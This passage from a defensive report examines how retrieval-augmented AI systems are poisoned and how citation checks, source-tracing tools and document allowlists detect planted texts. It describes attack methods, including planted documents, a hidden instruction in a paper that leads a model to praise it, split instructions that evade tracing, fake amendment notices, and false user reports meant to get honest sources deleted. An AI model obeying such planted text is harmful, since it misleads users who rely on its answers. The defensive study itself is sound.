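|---|---|---|---|---|
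| Support check | Does the cited text support the claim? | Should catch it | Passes it | Has nothing to compare |
| Source tracing | Which document drove the answer? | Can identify the real source | Can find it once someone doubts the answer | Cannot see it |
| Document filter | Is the document on an approved list? | Blocks the attacker's document if it is not listed | Blocks it if it is not listed | May cause the omission by blocking a good document |

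### Does the cited text support the claim?

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a support check in which an AI system must give the location of the evidence for each claim. The checker then fetches the passage from the original source. It compares exact values mechanically and sends claims that need interpretation to a second checker, which sees only the claim and the passage. If the first checker can't fetch the source, it rejects the claim.

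A language model usually judges the claims that need interpretation. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on deliberate errors. They produced a report on 25 topics, altered about 60% of its claims, and extracted 624 claim-citation pairs. One altered claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. A human reviewer settled the correct verdicts.

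The judges' F1 scores on factual support, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and the differences were within the margin of error. Judges with nearly identical scores can still make very different mistakes. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.670, accepted about 2% of the unsupported claims and rejected 45% of the supported ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.671, but accepted about 14% of the unsupported claims and rejected 18% of the supported ones. Human reviewers would waste more time rechecking supported claims with Gemini, but GPT-5.4-mini would let through about seven times as many unsupported ones.

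Agreement between these judges and people varies widely. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on roughly 90% of 70 clinical claims, each paired with a word-for-word quotation. In *GANDR* (2026), a tool for checking legal claims matched the annotators' verdicts only 45.8% of the time, although the two annotators agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. Often the tool and the annotators both marked a claim as lacking support but labeled the problem differently. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that software and researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether research claims were fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the software accepted a claim that the researchers did not, which is the worse mistake if someone is trying to deceive the checker.

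Software can also repair citations. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) compares citations with the retrieved articles after the model has written its answer and corrects those that do not match. This raised the system's overall accuracy by a relative 15.46%. If an attacker had misdirected a citation, the repair might point it back to the attacker's document. That would reveal the likely origin of the claim but also give the false answer a citation that supports it.

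A perfect support check would still miss unsuitable sources. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used a language model to grade 761,495 citations from ten AI search models. The grading model classified 30.6% of the citations as distorting their source and 27.1% as coming from a kind of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. An unsuitable source was the only fault in 19.8% of all citations, so a support check would have passed them.

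The faults also varied by model. GPT-5 distorted its source in 42.3% of citations but cited an unsuitable one in 8.0%. For Claude Haiku, the rates were 12.3% and 30.1%. A company that tested only whether sources supported the claims would have preferred Claude Haiku and missed how often it cited unsuitable sources.

Checking the type of source would help against a supplement company's blog, but less against a planted page that passes for independent research. The checker needs other evidence to tell that such a page is false. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found that AI security agents were highly likely to adopt a planted claim when they had neither competing evidence nor strong knowledge of their own. An attacker may also target the checker. *GPE* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checking systems, includes passages written to look like official documents and dictate the verdict.

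### Which document drove the answer?

Source tracing can find a planted document even when the document fully supports the answer. The removal test is one form of tracing, but it can miss planted documents that repeat the same claim, because removing one leaves the others in place. Two tools from 2025 are designed to overcome this problem.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly an answer draws on each text by using attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. It counts only the few words in each text with the highest weights. When several texts push the model towards the same answer, they share its attention and each looks less important. A planted text stands out more when some of the others are left out, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the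 texts, and averages the results.

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 100 questions from each of three datasets. They planted five false texts per question in the collection, retrieved 50 texts, and asked each tracing method to pick the five most influential. These are the results on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from more than one document:

| Method | Planted texts found | Time per answer |
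|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 95% | 8 seconds |
| TracLLM, the best earlier method | 80% | 135 seconds |
| ContextCite | 74% | 170 seconds |
| Removal test | 27% | 27 seconds |

In these tests, AttnTrace always picked five texts, however many the researchers had planted. When they planted only three, at least two of the five picks were texts they had not planted. The tool ranks texts by their influence on the answer. A high rank does not show that a text is false, because correct answers also depend on influential texts.

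In another test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. The model strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage containing the instruction as the most influential in the 18,350-word paper. The tool can't read the attention weights of a closed model such as GPT-4o-mini, so it used those of a small open model instead.

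Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, built a tool called RAGOrigin that starts from a user's report containing a question and the wrong answer. It then works in three stages:

1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and gives the texts to the model five at a time. It continues until at least half the groups tested fail to produce the wrong answer. This usually narrows millions of texts to a few dozen.
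2. It scores each remaining text on its similarity to the question, how well the text would let a model predict the question, and how likely the text makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
3. It divides the texts into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group as planted.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks on seven datasets. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of innocent texts and missed almost no planted ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rates from 69–100% to 1% or less. Each search took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

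Zhang and colleagues ran ContextCite on one of the datasets for comparison. The tool removes different combinations of texts, measures how the answer's probability changes, and fits a simple formula to estimate each text's influence. Across nine attacks it classified 64% to 76% of texts correctly, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 24% to 36%. AttriBoT, the faster form of the removal test, did worse, at 53% to 69%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to both tools' reliance on a single measure of influence. An auditor who deleted every text ContextCite flagged would lose a lot of legitimate material, though the tool may still help explain ordinary answers.

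The designers of AttnTrace and RAGOrigin both tested their tools against attackers who knew how the tools worked, which is unusual. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, found that most used general question sets and attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Results can also change when someone else designs the test. Zhang and colleagues report that RAGOrigin was at least 96% accurate when two planted texts had to work together, but Wang and colleagues found that it performed poorly when an attacker split an instruction into four parts. A likely reason is that each text in the first test began with the target question, so it still looked highly relevant by itself.

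Tracing has to start from a suspicion. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method that looks for planted documents without knowing the wrong answer in advance, but RAGOrigin depends on an honest report. Because it always divides the texts into two groups, it will flag some of them even if the reported answer was correct. A supplement company could report an accurate answer as false to get the operator to delete the clinical trial behind it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that a person verify the reports.

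To find errors that came from the model's memory, they also suggest simply asking the question again without any documents. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the documents probably didn't cause the error. Their tool correctly identified 97% of such errors. In the earlier hospital chatbot example, the staff could have learned from this test that correcting the guideline might not be enough.

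### Is the document on an approved list?

A document filter can exclude any text that nobody has approved, without having to determine whether the text is true or influential. This approach suits a hospital or a government department better than a search engine covering the open web.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a filter on UK building guidance. The master's thesis was completed in November 2026, and its hypotheses were registered before the first attack. It used LightRAG, an open-source system that answers from passages of text and from a graph of people, things and rules, whose short descriptions a language model writes from the documents. The questions asked for values such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

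The filter checked each passage against a list of official files and their hashes. It added points to passages from listed, unaltered files and subtracted points from all others, so planted passages ranked too low to reach the model. The hashes would also reveal whether someone had rewritten a listed document.

The main comparison covered 72 questions that the attack targeted and 78 that it did not, with three runs of each:

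| Defence | Attack succeeded | Refused, targeted questions | Correct, targeted questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Document filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Both | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The filter worked well, but the citation check stopped attacks mostly by withholding answers. It compared each sentence with the cited evidence and let the answer through only if the evidence confirmed it. In this batch it found no contradictions, only sentences it could not confirm. A company that reported only the 0% in the last row would appear to have the best defence, even though its system refused most questions.

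The filter blocked every planted passage, but the attack still succeeded in five of the 216 runs on targeted questions, and none of those five answers cited a planted passage. The filter did not block the descriptions that LightRAG had already written in its graph from the planted documents, and those descriptions carry no record of which document they came from. The thesis reports that in the full input for two such questions from a later batch, the false claim appeared in the graph descriptions every time and never in the passages.

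The filter also could not distinguish a planted new document from a genuine amendment, because neither was on the list. To test how this affected genuine amendments, He added a real 2026 amendment without listing it and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was listed and three when it was absent. The unlisted amendment still informed the answers because its wording reached the model through the same graph descriptions that carried the planted claims. If the system closed that route, the filter would probably block the amendment as well, and the answers would omit the current rule.

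An attacker can exploit this uncertainty about new rules. In three more cases, the thesis added an invented notice of a 2026 amendment, such as one changing a stair width from 800 to 900 millimetres. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current. Automatic scoring marked many correct because they also gave the old value.

These results come from one system, one language model and a small collection of official documents. They may also depend on the settings, since a variant of the filter that searched the graph differently lowered accuracy on clean questions by 32 percentage points. A person still has to decide which documents belong on the list, and the protection depends on that person spotting false amendments and quickly approving real ones.

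### False alarms

An operator could run a detector on every answer and send the suspicious ones to an auditor. The difficulty is that tampered answers are probably rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 10 of them tampered with, and a detector catches 80% of the tampered answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5, or about 500

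Only about one alarm in 63 is real. If an auditor spends ten minutes on each alarm, finding the eight tampered answers takes about 85 hours. Most auditors would start dismissing alarms long before then.

These rates are invented but not especially pessimistic. Wang and colleagues gave long documents to DataSentinel, a detector of hidden instructions, and it flagged all of them, including the clean ones. When AttnTrace first picked out the three most influential passages, the detector wrongly flagged 6% of clean cases and missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

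Support checks could produce even more alarms, because systems make so many citation errors even without an attack. If nearly a third of citations distort their sources, as Seo and colleagues found, even a perfect support check would flag a very large number of answers that nobody had tampered with. Those alarms would help improve the system, but they would make the few that pointed to an attacker hard to find.

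A second check reduces false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same rates, it would leave about six true alarms and 25 false ones. Two checkers built on similar language models will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Reports from users help more, because they increase the share of tampered answers among those the detector examines. If 10 of every 100 reported answers involved tampering, the same detector would raise eight true alarms and only four or five false ones. An auditor could realistically investigate all of them.

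### Pooled checking

Not every reader has to check for everyone to benefit. Suppose people check 1% of answers and notice half of the faults in the ones they check. A tampered answer then has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of exposure, so it escapes 99.5% of the time. A campaign that touches 1,000 answers has to escape every time:

0.995^1000 ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7%

Someone is therefore very likely to notice a large campaign, even if hardly anyone checks. An attacker who wants to mislead one judge or one patient needs to tamper with only one answer, and pooled checking offers almost no protection against that. Even a large campaign would mislead many people before anyone noticed, since the first detection would come, on average, at about the 200th tampered answer.

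The 0.7% figure holds only if every check is independent. If all 1,000 answers cite the same planted page, people who check will probably succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all campaigns are obvious to everyone who checks and the other half fool everyone. The average noticing rate is still 50%, but about half of the campaigns go unnoticed.

Convincing forgeries and planted sources also lower the noticing rate. If 1% of answers still get checked, the chance of escape rises quickly as that rate falls:

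| Faults noticed when someone checks | Campaign of 1,000 answers escapes | Single answer escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 61% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.99% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If people notice half of the faults but only one in ten reports what they found, the operator does not learn of 61% of campaigns, as in the second row.

An organisation can protect individual answers by concentrating its checks. If a hospital had a pharmacist review every answer about doses, and the pharmacist noticed errors 50% of the time, it would catch half of the single targeted errors in those answers, compared with one in 200 under the original assumptions. It could check only a small class of answers this thoroughly, so it would have to decide in advance which mistakes would do the most harm.

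### What auditors need

Auditors can investigate a reported answer properly only if the operator has kept a log of how the system produced it. The log should include the question, the ranked list of retrieved documents, the text that reached the model, the answer and its citations. It should store copies of the documents' text as well as their web addresses, because an attacker can change or delete a planted page after the system has used it. In a system like LightRAG, the log should also include the descriptions from the knowledge graph and the documents they came from.

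The tool in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) uses the logged question, answer and retrieved passages to find the words that best explain a bad answer. The checker in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* keeps a record of both accepted and rejected claims, so an auditor can look for repeated attempts to introduce the same falsehood.

Logs also give auditors their best chance of finding omitted sources, because auditors can see in the ranked list of retrieved sources when the system found a rebuttal and left it out. If the system never retrieved the rebuttal, auditors still have to search for it independently.

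A dishonest operator could alter or withhold the logs. Ansari found that existing tools for monitoring deployed AI systems are ready only when the operator cooperates, and discussed proposals for cloud companies to keep records as intermediaries. A copy held by another company would make later changes easier to detect, but would not prove that the operator had recorded everything honestly. Logs also contain people's questions about their health, money and legal problems, so keeping them longer and giving more people access would reduce privacy.

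Users need a way to report problems, and it should automatically record the question and the exact answer. The operator should have a person review each report before removing a document. Otherwise, attackers can use reports to get honest sources deleted.

Finally, someone must have both the duty and the authority to act. He recommends that organisations treat the right to add documents as a privileged role, admit documents through an authenticated and logged process before indexing, and have a competent person confirm safety-critical values. The organisation also needs someone who must respond to reports by a deadline, remove a planted document and everything the system derived from it, and warn the people who received the false answer, which that person can't do without logs showing who they are.
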